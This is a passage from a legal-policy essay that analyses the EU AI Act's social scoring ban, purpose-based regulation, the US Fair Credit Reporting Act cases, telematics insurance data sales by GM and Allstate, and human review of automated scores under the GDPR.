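According to Galli, by 2023 an association called Crop News was publishing Mevaluate's ratings, still calculated with Mevaluate's algorithm. Members could see only a notice of an offence or default, without a rating, for people outside the scheme. The service exists to pass one party's assessment of a person on to the next party who deals with her.

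A beSpacific blog post about the acquisition, *Bloomberg*, quotes Trooly's claim to work with large financial institutions, peer-to-peer marketplaces, marketers and employers. Sift, a San Francisco company that sells fraud scores to online businesses, uses signals from across its customers' sites to improve its estimates.

The case for sharing between platforms is strongest when both face the same risk. Someone who pays with stolen cards on one marketplace can open an account on another the same evening, so the second marketplace has a good reason to want a warning. The Commission's allowance for fraud checks based on objectively relevant sources should cover such warnings.

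A general trust score is harder to defend. Suppose a letting site receives a score of 41 out of 100 for an applicant and refuses her. The score may reflect disputed payments, cancelled taxis or the people she associates with. Under the Guidelines, the site would have to show an inspector that the system used only data related to the context in which the site applied the score, and the firm that supplied the score would have to show the same for its own part. The site cannot do that because it doesn't know what went into the score.

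The ban does not apply if the letting site imports a plain star average and rejects, say, anyone whose rating as a taxi passenger is below 4.5, because neither the average nor the cut-off involves AI. This is so even though the context test looks hard to pass, since a landlord can learn little from a passenger's manners in a car about whether she will pay the rent. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, which forbids using personal data for purposes incompatible with the one for which the platform collected them.

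A shared reputation score that falls outside the ban may also fall outside the Act's high-risk duties. Galli pointed out that the 2021 draft listed scores for particular uses, such as hiring and credit, but not general scores of a person's reputation, even if employers or lenders might later act on them. The final list also omits general scores. Whether the high-risk duties apply to a firm that sells one trust score to hosts, employers and lenders could therefore depend on which of those uses it names in its sales material.

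## Bans that depend on what the score is for

A brochure's wording can matter so much because a rule defined by purpose depends on what someone, usually the seller, says the system is for or intends it to do.

The purpose of a score can mean three things. Its declared purpose is what the seller writes in the manual and sales material. The purpose evident from its design is what an outsider could work out from the input data and the form of the result. Its actual use is what the buyer does with it.

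Suppose a company sells employers a program that, according to its manual, helps managers write polite letters to job applicants. The program collects each applicant's work history and social media posts and returns a score from 0 to 100, showing scores below 40 in red. One employer rejects every applicant with a red score. Under a rule that considers only the declared purpose, the program is a writing aid, even though it appears designed for choosing staff and the employer uses it that way.

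### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's rules start from a system's declared purpose, which the Act calls the intended purpose. *Article 3* has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for other uses that a provider could have predicted. The Act does not forbid such misuse in itself, but Genicot notes that the provider of a high-risk system has to reduce the risks the misuse creates, and suggests that choosing new employees by their credit scores might be an example of it.

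Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, describes intended purpose as a concept typical of product safety law. It suits a lawnmower, which has one obvious use, much better than a general-purpose AI system, which can draft a poem or rank job applicants. Bertuzzi reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to limit their exposure to the Act.

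The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would make that harder. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. A firm that sells one trust score to hosts, employers and lenders would therefore gain little from describing the score's purpose vaguely. The letter-writing program would become a high-risk system if its website showed a manager sorting applicants by colour.

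The draft also addresses two ways of avoiding the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and the Commission would assess several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. So the company could not avoid the rules by selling one program to read the posts and another to calculate the score. An employer who bought a writing aid and repurposed it to select staff would take on the provider's duties, because the Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

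A seller who lies consistently may still avoid the ban. If every document describes the program as a writing aid and no example suggests otherwise, an inspector will discover its real purpose only by comparing the documents with what the program does.

The social scoring ban depends less on a system's declared purpose. The European Commission reads it as covering systems intended or used to evaluate people, so a manual that states a harmless purpose does not protect a buyer whose use meets the other conditions. The ban on predicting crimes from profiles is narrower in this respect, since it covers putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose".

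Sellers also cannot rely on the manual alone to comply with the ban. The Commission expects them not to market a system reasonably likely to be put directly to a banned use, and to take feasible precautions against foreseeable misuse. Their terms should exclude banned uses, and they should act if they learn that a customer is ignoring this, though the Commission does not want them to monitor everything their customers do.

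### Lawful evaluation "for a specific purpose"

Purpose has a larger role in the preamble, and the idea behind the exemption in Recital 31 predates the Act. Genicot recounts that in 2019 an expert group advising the Commission accepted that scoring within one domain was already common. The group objected to "normative citizen scoring", meaning a general assessment of someone's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in all aspects of life and on a large scale. The preamble to the Commission's 2021 draft accordingly described social scoring as scoring for general purposes.

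The final preamble dropped that description, but it protects scoring for specific purposes, and Genicot infers that scores without a specific purpose should be forbidden. He also notes that the article itself contains no purpose test. The ban can also cover a single-purpose score, which fails the context test if its data came from an unrelated part of life.

EU courts use recitals, such as Recital 31, to interpret a law's articles, but they do not allow a recital to override an article. A lender whose score meets every condition of Article 5(1)(c) therefore cannot argue that the score is exempt because it has a specific purpose.

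The word "lawful" in the recital is also a problem, because an evaluation that breaches the ban is not lawful. In its Guidelines, the Commission protects scoring that serves a specific purpose if the data came from a related context and any bad treatment is justified and proportionate. These conditions repeat the ban's own context and proportionality tests, so a scorer who meets them would have escaped the ban without the recital.

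The recital is more useful as a reference to other laws. The Commission accepts that a scorer may stay outside the ban by complying with legislation for its own sector, if that legislation specifies which data are relevant and ensures fair treatment. On this reading, naming a purpose helps a scorer only because the rules for that purpose then apply, and some purposes have far more detailed rules than others.

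### Credit scoring as the model exemption

Credit scoring has some of the most detailed rules. The Commission places it outside the ban if the score is based on the customer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances relevant to creditworthiness, and the lender complies with consumer protection law on data and safeguards. A credit purpose alone is not enough, as the Commission shows with its example of the agency that bases housing loans on unrelated characteristics.

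The Commission mainly has in mind *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive. While legislators were working on it, the EDPS (2021) urged them to specify which categories of data lenders should and should not process. Article 18 now requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender may ask for less before a €300 loan than before a €30,000 one. Lenders may not use the sensitive data that the GDPR treats as special categories, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. They also may not use social networks as an external source of information, and a separate provision stops them from obtaining the same data through a credit database.

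The Directive also requires lenders to make the assessment in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. If they use automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and have the decision reviewed.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for member states to write these rules into national law and 20 November 2026 as the date for applying them. By the second date, the ban on social scoring had applied for more than 21 months. During that time, the EU's older consumer credit directive required lenders to have "sufficient information" but did not exclude social networks as a source. The Commission's model exemption therefore relied on data limits that did not yet bind most lenders, unless national law already imposed similar ones.

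The Directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. For mortgages, an earlier directive limits the assessment to financial and economic circumstances but does not mention social networks.

Even where the Directive applies, "economic circumstances" is a loose phrase. Genicot cites lenders and researchers who have tried using the hour when someone applies online, the time she spends reading the terms and conditions, and her network of telephone contacts. One company offers psychometric tests for applicants without a credit history. Some in the industry sum this up as "all data is credit data". A lender could argue that an application at three in the morning is evidence of financial distress, but it would have trouble calling the hour a financial circumstance. Because such data may well predict repayment, the label "credit scoring" would not rule them out, and only the Directive's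 restriction to finances does.

Restricting the data a score may use does not stop the permitted data from revealing other things about a person. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) treats credit scoring and banned social scoring as methodologically similar and distinguishes them mainly by the data they use. He warns that apparently neutral data points can act as proxies for race or gender. A list of spending categories might also include payments to a church, which could reveal a person's religion.

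A lender that breached the Directive would not automatically breach the AI Act, since the ban covers only scores that meet all its conditions. But a lender that scored people on their friends' posts would lose its best argument that the ban does not apply. A landlord cannot make that argument, because EU law has no comparable list of data for scoring tenants. He can name a purpose as specific as the lender's, but an inspector would have much less guidance on which data are relevant to it.

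### The US Fair Credit Reporting Act

US law has dealt with declared purposes since at least 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act to regulate agencies that compiled files on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The act imposes duties on those who supply or use "consumer reports", which it defines largely by what they are for, but it does not ban scoring.

A report can contain almost anything about a person, including her character, general reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living". It counts as a consumer report if the information in it is used, is expected to be used or was collected to help decide whether she is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something else the Act lists. Whether a use was expected depends partly on what the seller could tell from its own product and customers.

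The report must also come from a consumer reporting agency, which EPIC claimed Airbnb was. Purpose matters here too, because an organisation that sells the same files for a reason other than supplying consumer reports may not count as an agency.

Agencies may supply reports only for purposes the Act permits. They must investigate disputes and fulfil the duties on accuracy and access to files that EPIC wanted Airbnb to meet. A lender or employer who rejects someone because of a report must tell them so. Complying is expensive, so a company that sells personal data has good reason to insist that it is not an agency and to forbid customers to use its files to choose staff, tenants or borrowers.

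The website Spokeo combined public records with online data to build profiles that could include a person's address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity, religion, photographs and social network activity. According to the FTC, Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters and background screening firms from 2008 to 2010, and used the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume" to appeal to human resources staff. In 2010 it changed its terms of service to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use the site for purposes covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

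The FTC alleged that Spokeo was nonetheless a consumer reporting agency, because it had done nothing to stop existing customers, including those who had joined through its pages for recruiters, from using its profiles as before. The FTC also alleged that Spokeo had failed to check that customers had a permitted purpose, ensure that its profiles were accurate, or tell customers that they had to notify people they rejected. Spokeo settled in June 2012 for $800,000. The case was the FTC's first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening.

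In January 2013 the FTC settled a similar case with Filiquarian Publishing, which sold mobile apps for searching criminal records. The company stated in a disclaimer that the apps did not comply with the Act and were not for screening employees, but it advertised them to people who were hiring. The FTC treated the advertising as better evidence of how the company expected customers to use the apps. Both cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a court ruling on how far a disclaimer protects a company.

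In 2019, a federal appeals court held in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* that a company is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports. The Georgia Department of Public Health had refused Kidd a job after a search of Thomson Reuters's CLEAR database wrongly showed a theft conviction. Although the department had used the information to make a hiring decision, the court found that Thomson Reuters did not intend to supply consumer reports. The company's contracts forbade customers to use CLEAR for purposes covered by the Act, and it had taken steps to make them comply.

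The two outcomes are consistent, since Spokeo had marketed to recruiters and Thomson Reuters had tried to keep them out. It would be hard to blame a seller when a customer breaks a contract that the seller tries to enforce. But the applicant lost a job over a conviction that did not exist, and could not hold the seller to the Act's rules on accuracy because whether they applied depended on the seller's purpose, not the buyer's.

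In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act, proposed a rule to bring more data brokers under it. Information would have counted as a consumer report if a buyer used it for a covered purpose, even if the seller had neither intended nor expected that use. When a broker sold information on a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income, it would generally have counted as a consumer report whatever the buyer wanted it for.

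The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership. It considered the rule not necessary or appropriate at that time and no longer consistent with its interpretation of the Act. Sellers outside the Act can therefore still rely on a disclaimer, as long as their marketing and dealings with customers match it.

### The argument from functional equivalence

Kidd's case suggests a general objection to bans defined by a score's purpose, which is that they still permit other systems that do the same work.

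1. Social scoring is wrong because of what a score does to the people scored.
2. A system with a permitted purpose can do the same to them as a banned one.
3. A purpose-defined ban spares that system because of its stated purpose.
4. So the ban misses some of the wrong that it exists to prevent.

The wrong in a score does not seem to lie entirely in its effect. The premise that it does is plausible, and Genicot's reading of Article 5(1)(c), on which consequences count and intentions do not, gives it some support. But suppose two women each fail to get a loan of €3,000. One has debts that already take up most of her wages. The other has a good income, but the lender uses a score that marks her down for never volunteering. Only the second has an obvious complaint, although both lose the same loan.

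A defender of the argument can reply that the wrong lies in unjustifiable effects. That is a better premise, but it makes purpose relevant again, because only an aim can justify a refusal. Refusing the first woman protects her from a debt she cannot repay and the lender from a loss. The Commission likewise considers bad treatment unjustified if it has no legitimate aim. The relevant aim is the one the refusal actually serves, which may differ from the advertised one.

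A stated purpose also shapes people's expectations. A woman who knows that lenders consider only her finances can criticise the mayor, keep unpopular friends and skip the neighbourhood clean-up without worrying about her next loan. Under a general score, she would have to consider how each might affect her score. This difference affects her even if she never applies for a loan, so it matters when comparing the two systems. But it depends on her knowing the purpose and the scorer keeping to it. Few of the people Spokeo profiled can have had any expectations about recruiters reading their profiles, since they had never dealt with the company.

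A permitted system might differ from a banned one because its stated purpose limits the data it uses. This is now largely true of consumer credit in the EU, because the Directive limits the data lenders can use. A lender that obeys it cannot build a score from posts and friendships, so its system uses different data from a general social score and is not functionally equivalent to one, however harsh its refusals. Without such a law, a lender using telephone contacts and personality tests could call its product credit scoring just as truthfully as a lender using payslips. The GDPR requires a specified purpose in every sector, but Genicot notes that its limit on reusing data has exceptions.

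Some statutes spare a system because of its stated purpose more readily than others. The EU ban does so least, as the Commission's examples of the credit agency and the life insurer show. The high-risk list is easier to avoid because it relies on intended purpose, although the 2026 draft would let inspectors consider everything the provider publishes. The Texas ban is easier still to avoid because it requires intent. After *Kidd*, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also spares some sellers because of their purpose, but they must do more than state that purpose.

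Defenders of purpose-defined rules can also argue that a stated purpose makes the scorer answerable. An inspector can compare the stated purpose with how the company sells the system, and a customer who departs from it may take on new duties. The FTC caught Spokeo partly through Spokeo's own advertising. This is a good reason to require a declared purpose, but only if the purpose is specific enough that a company could violate it. A provider that declares "risk assessment" has ruled out almost nothing. The argument also gives no reason to treat the declaration as decisive, since comparing it with the facts is useful only if the facts can override it.

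The conclusion that the ban misses some of the wrong is therefore strongest where a declared or intended purpose is decisive, as it can be in Texas. It is weaker against the EU ban, which a scorer cannot escape by naming a purpose. Even where the conclusion holds, it does not follow that lawmakers should ban every equivalent system. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets employers buy reports on applicants, but it requires accuracy, and notice when an employer rejects someone because of a report. If the Act had covered the CLEAR search, those duties might have given Kidd a chance to correct the record without a ban on the database.

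## Data from an unrelated context: telematics and car insurance

A car insurer can state its purpose honestly and still base a premium on how often the customer eats out. The context test addresses such cases by comparing the area of life in which a score leads to worse treatment with the one in which the data were, in the Act's words, "originally generated or collected".

An inspector applying the test would start with where the data were first collected. The word "originally" matters because personal data often pass through several firms before anyone uses them. If a supermarket sells its loyalty-card records to a data broker, and the broker sells them to an insurer labelled "motor risk indicators", the data still come from shopping. The inspector would then look at where the worse treatment occurs, which is obvious for an insurance premium. Deciding whether the two contexts are unrelated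 is harder, because the Act does not define "unrelated".

The European Commission treats data as unrelated if they have no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, or if a system uses them in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. It says such uses mostly go against people's reasonable expectations and break data protection law. One of its examples is a public agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work. Age and education are relevant to that decision, but marital status and chronic illness have no apparent connection to it.

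Marital status doesn't belong to any one area of life, so the objection must be that it has no bearing on the decision, rather than to where the agency found it. The Commission therefore tests for relevance as much as for origin. An insurer with enough data could claim that almost anything is relevant, but the word "apparent" may limit this. Anyone can see why a car insurer cares about speeding, whereas only a statistical model would reveal a link between claims and restaurant bills. A court could reasonably insist on a connection that people can see, though the Commission does not go that far.

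### Contextual integrity and purpose limitation

The idea that information belongs to a context is older than the Act. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in 2004 under the name contextual integrity. On her account, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her epilepsy with a neurologist, but she has a serious complaint if the doctor sells the same fact to her employer.

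Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed the resemblance when they analysed the 2021 draft, and thought the draft's version of the context test was there to keep reputation systems outside the ban. The resemblance is only partial. For Nissenbaum, the doctor does wrong as soon as she sells the record, but the ban applies only if a score leads or could lead to worse treatment. The terms on which information is shared also matter more in Nissenbaum's theory. The doctor could properly send the record to the employer if the patient asked her to, while the ban makes no exception for consent.

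The GDPR has its own rule on reusing data, called purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link with the original purpose, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the new use's possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. The person's consent, or certain laws, can authorise an otherwise incompatible use.

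Purpose limitation compares purposes and the context test compares areas of life, so a system can pass one rule and break the other. Suppose a car insurer records a customer's location so that it can send an ambulance after a crash, and later uses the same records to price her policy. The new purpose may well be incompatible with the original one, but the data has stayed within the context of car insurance. Another customer freely agrees to let the insurer read her bank statements. The insurer may then satisfy purpose limitation but still fail the context test if its score raises her premium because she eats out.

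Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the draft's context test to be difficult to apply, because it was unclear how narrowly or widely to define a context. They were discussing welfare scoring, but car insurance raises the same problem. On a narrow view, the context is this policy with this insurer, and only data from the insurer's own device belong to it. On a wider view, the context is driving, which brings in traffic fines and garage bills. An insurer might prefer "risk-taking", which would bring in gambling and mountaineering. All three are relevant to a car insurer, and the outcome depends on which one the inspector adopts.

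The Commission has not chosen a level and calls for a case-by-case assessment that considers the purpose of the evaluation and where the data came from. Its reference to reasonable expectations narrows the choice somewhat, since few drivers would consider their climbing holidays and their car part of the same context.

### How a telematics score sets a price

Telematics insurers collect driving data from a box in the car, the car's own sensors or a phone. The device records position, speed and acceleration, and software identifies events in the data, such as braking above a certain force or driving after midnight. The insurer usually converts these events into rates or shares to compare people who drive different distances. It then uses the records and claims of past drivers to estimate how much each habit raises the risk of a crash, much as a lender weights the characteristics of past borrowers.

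Insurers rarely publish their weights. Tesla, which sells insurance as well as cars, published the weights for its Safety Score when it introduced the score in 2021. The first version predicted collisions per million miles from five measures. A driver with a clean record had a predicted rate of 0.683 and scored 100. The formula multiplied that rate by 1.127 for each percentage point of hard braking, meaning the share of the car's braking time that exceeded 0.3 g. It applied smaller multipliers for collision warnings, sharp turns and following too closely, and multiplied the result by 1.317 if the car had shut off its driver assistance because the driver ignored its warnings. For a driver whose only fault was 3% hard braking, the predicted rate was 43% higher, at 0.978, and the score was 93. Later versions also counted late-night driving.

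An insurer still has to turn the prediction into a price. Suppose it charges the driver with the clean record €600 a year, of which €450 covers her expected claims and €150 covers its own costs. If the other driver drives the same distance, his expected claims are about €645 and his premium is about €795. If he drives half as far, his expected claims also halve, and he pays about €472. He pays less than she does despite his worse score because the premium depends on distance as well as driving style.

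A system like this probably meets most of the conditions of the ban. A model that learned its weights from past claims would probably count as AI, although a flat charge per kilometre would not. Driving habits are social behaviour on the Commission's broad reading, the data cover a period of time, and the higher premium is unfavourable treatment. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the context test and the proportionality test.

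### Cases between driving data and bank records

The Commission permits an insurer that offers telematics tariffs to charge a policyholder more when the device shows speeding or other unsafe driving, provided the increase is proportionate to the risky behaviour. The Guidelines give the opposite example of a life insurer that sets premiums using spending data from a bank. The car insurer uses driving data to price driving risk, and a customer who chose such a tariff knows about the device. The life insurer uses data that the customer shared with another company for a different reason.

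The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the Commission simply stipulates that the spending data have nothing to do with eligibility for life cover. Some spending is relevant. For example, life insurers commonly ask applicants whether they smoke, and a weekly payment to a tobacconist is evidence of smoking. An insurer could count that payment if the test were relevance, but not if the test were where the data came from. The wording of the Act favours the second test, so an insurer would do better to ask the applicant directly.

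The same difficulty arises if a life insurer buys driving records. Speeding can kill the driver, so the link to life insurance is clear enough. But someone who fitted a device to get cheaper car insurance would hardly expect it to affect their life policy. A landlord, or an employer hiring for a desk job, could not even claim that the records were relevant.

**Night shifts.** A nurse drives home from the hospital at three in the morning, sober and within the speed limit. Her insurer marks her down because crashes are more common at night. The context test gives her little help, because the time of a car journey is a fact about driving. The Commission's permitted example covers unsafe driving, and she has not driven unsafely, so she may have an objection, but it would have to be that the higher premium is unjustified. The context test would help her only if the insurer used her hours for something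 other than driving risk, such as judging her finances. It might infer that she works shifts and therefore has an irregular income, and then ask her to pay the whole year's premium in advance.

**Location.** An insurer needs to know which road a car is on to tell whether it is speeding. It may also want to know where the car is parked overnight, since theft rates vary by neighbourhood. The same coordinates show which clinic, bar or mosque the driver visits. Because all this information comes from one device, an inspector cannot tell from the device alone which context the data belongs to. A score that counts speeding uses information about driving, but one that counts visits to a clinic uses information about health, even though the insurer collected both from the car.

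Handling a phone while driving is dangerous, and an app can detect that someone picked up their phone while it was moving at 80 km/h. This is clearly relevant to driving risk if the person was driving. But if the app mistakes a bus passenger for a driver, it scores her on behaviour in a different setting, where using a phone harms nobody. An insurer whose app recorded whom she called would also be collecting data that goes beyond driving.

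Many people give a weather app their location for rain warnings. If the app's owner sells their speeds to a car insurer, the Act's phrase "generated or collected" could refer to either of two contexts. The drivers generated the data by driving, which is related to car insurance, but the app collected them for a weather forecast, which is not. The Act does not specify which context prevails. The Commission's remark about reasonable expectations counts against the insurer. So does its guidance that, in an inspection, the provider and deployer should show that the data "were lawfully collected", which would be hard if the app had never told its users about the sale.

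Car insurers can also use data unrelated to driving, as many in the United States do with credit records.

### General Motors and OnStar

General Motors (GM) sold driving data for years while telling customers that it would not, according to several US authorities. According to Oregon's complaint, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*, GM launched Smart Driver in 2015 as part of OnStar, its connected-car service, and presented it as a way to help people drive more safely. The feature recorded hard braking, acceleration and cornering, high speeds, seat belt use, late-night driving and trip times. GM began selling the data to Verisk Analytics in 2015 and made a similar deal with LexisNexis Risk Solutions in 2019. Both data brokers turned the records into driver reports and ratings, which some insurers used to set rates. Oregon put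 GM's income from these sales at more than $20 million.

Some customers also joined a discount programme for which GM promised to share only anonymous data, but the states alleged that it sold identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver. GM also told 370,000 enrolled drivers that they had not signed up. Separately, it recorded each car's precise location every three seconds once the ignition was on, and licensed the data to Wejo, a British connected-car data company.

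In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that carmakers were passing driving data to insurers. GM told Carrier Management (2026) that it had discontinued Smart Driver in 2024.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint and proposed order against GM, alleging that it had used a misleading enrolment process and sold the data without drivers' consent. According to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, the FTC also alleged that insurers had used the brokers' reports to deny cover as well as to set rates. The FTC made the order final on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). The order bars GM from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years GM must also obtain express consent before collecting, using or sharing data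 from connected cars, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to emergency services. It must let drivers obtain and delete their data, and turn off precise location tracking if their car allows it.

California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026, for $12.75 million, and a Napa County court filed the final judgment on 12 May. GM may not sell driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and must delete most of the data it has kept. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) describes the case as the state's first to enforce data minimisation, the rule that a business should collect and keep no more data than it needs. The state also relied on purpose limitation. California added both rules to its privacy law in 2023. *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026), by the law firm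 Loeb & Loeb, highlights the state's argument in the complaint that a driver-rating service was incompatible with the reason GM collected the data, and that disclosing the insurance use would not have changed this.

California does not let insurers use driving behaviour to set rates, and the state found that its drivers had not paid more because GM sold their data. In the state's view, GM had still broken the law by selling the data for an unrelated purpose. The EU's context test applies only if a system treats people worse or could do so. On its own, the test would not have covered GM's sales to the brokers if no score could have affected anyone. The California rule applies earlier, when a company first passes the data on.

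The largest settlement came on 29 October 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. The states' claims covered nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so the payment is about $21 per driver. The terms resemble the FTC's. GM must get express consent before it collects or discloses driving and location data. It must also oversee and train its dealers so that they do not enrol buyers without consent, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*.

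Texas had sued GM in August 2024, before any of these settlements. Claims Journal's *Texas Sues GM for Allegedly Violating Drivers’ Privacy* (2024) reported state Attorney General Ken Paxton's claim that companies had used GM's data to compile "Driving Scores" on more than 1.8 million Texans. The scores counted late-night driving as a "bad" habit, along with speeding and unfastened seat belts. Quartz reported that Paxton sued under the state's deceptive trade practices law and asked for civil penalties and the destruction of the data. The suit appears to still be open.

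The EU ban might not cover a scheme like GM's if the insurers used only driving behaviour. The data came from customers' driving and the worse treatment affected their car insurance, so the two contexts are related unless "context" is read very narrowly. The drivers' strongest complaint is that GM misled them. The Commission would take this into account, but the Act does not make it a condition of the ban. The insurers would have to show that they used lawfully collected data, and GM's customers could turn to the GDPR, where consent and purpose limitation matter directly. An insurer that scored people on location records, such as where they parked on Sunday mornings, would have much more trouble with the context test.

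### Allstate and Arity

GM collected data from its own cars, but Texas accuses the insurer Allstate of collecting it from people who may never have dealt with the company. In a suit filed on 13 January 2025 against Allstate Corporation and five subsidiaries, the state alleged that one subsidiary, Arity, paid app developers to include its tracking software in their apps. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), the state claimed that the companies had gathered trillions of miles of location data from more than 45 million people, used the data to decide whom to insure and at what price, and sold it to other insurers.

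The software recorded the phone's position, speed, direction and movements, including for drivers who had not enrolled in any tracking programme, according to Insurify's *Allstate Faces Data Collection Lawsuit from Texas Attorney General*. The article also cites earlier *New York Times* reporting that the sources of Arity's driving scores included Life360 (a family location-sharing app), MyRadar (a weather app) and GasBuddy (which lists petrol prices). Allstate replied in a statement to InsuranceNewsNet (*Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*) that Arity helps people get an accurate price after they consent in a simple and transparent way.

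Much therefore depends on what the app's users agreed to. If Allstate is right, they knew that an insurer might see the data, so their expectations no longer count against its use. If Texas is right, the case resembles the weather app example, with the added problem that the phone may record trips its owner took as a passenger. A driver with a poor score would not know which app was responsible or how to correct the record of those trips.

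No court has decided whether the allegations are true. On 10 April 2025 a district judge in Montgomery County held that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corporation, which is not based or incorporated in the state. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that he reached the same conclusion about Arity 875, an Allstate subsidiary. Texas appealed. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals heard argument over Arity 875 on 21 May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reports that the justices appeared divided. The chief justice scoffed at the argument that the company's conduct was too remote from Texas for the state's courts to hear the case. The appeal appears to be undecided.

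Texas's ban on social scoring would not help the state in either suit, because the ban applies only to governmental entities. The state has had to rely on its deception and privacy laws, which focus on what the companies told people. If GM or Allstate had obtained clear consent, Texas would have little left to argue against that company, however harshly insurers used the scores.

### The gap for motor insurance

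An EU insurer whose telematics system falls outside the ban has few other duties under the AI Act, because the high-risk list covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the lists of banned and high-risk systems, records stakeholders' concerns that the high-risk list omits motor, home, disability and professional liability insurance. They raised these concerns in a consultation that the Commission held in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses.

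The Commission did not propose to add motor insurance. Its AI Office will monitor this part of the list and gather data on actual harms, which could lead to an amendment. The Commission can add a use without new legislation if it falls within one of the eight areas the list already covers and poses a risk at least as great as the uses listed. Car insurance would fit easily into the area of essential services, so the argument is about whether its risk is great enough.

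A higher car premium usually does less harm than a life insurance premium that a sick applicant cannot afford, which can leave her family without support. But EU law requires drivers to have liability insurance, so a driver who cannot afford it cannot legally drive. A night worker who lives far from a bus route may lose their job as a result. Some countries limit this harm. In France, for example, a public body can require an insurer to provide the compulsory cover to a driver it has refused, at a price the body sets.

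Leaving car insurance off the list also makes it harder to find out whether it belongs there. Providers of high-risk systems have to document the data they use and the risks they find. The AI Act does not require this of telematics insurers, so the AI Office will have to collect evidence of harm from complaints, incident reports and the press. In the United States, official investigations of carmakers had already begun, but the public learned from a newspaper what GM's customers were paying for their driving data.

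## Scores that only inform a human decision

An insurer whose score fails the context test might keep the score and have an employee approve each premium, so that the software only advises and a person decides. Reviewers are cheap, so a rule on scoring achieves little if adding one is enough to avoid it. Whether it is enough depends on how large a part the score must play in a decision before the rule applies.

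EU rules differ on how much a decision must depend on a score before they apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers scores that play what the European Commission calls a "sufficiently important role". The Act's ban on predicting crimes, in Article 5(1)(d), also uses "solely", but there the word refers to the information behind a prediction, not to whether a person took part.

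### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. An organisation may automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

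An organisation can try to avoid these obligations by putting an employee between the score and the decision. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in joint guidelines of 2018, which required that the employee's involvement be more than a token gesture and that the employee have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Someone who clicks "accept" on every recommendation does not count. But a rejected applicant sees only a signed letter, and showing that the review was a token gesture takes evidence from inside the organisation.

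### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much less useful for credit agencies to argue that their scores only inform a human decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

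The Wiesbaden court had noticed that if only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ, because the GDPR imposes that duty for automated decisions. The lender might have to explain the score, but could not, because it did not know how the score worked.

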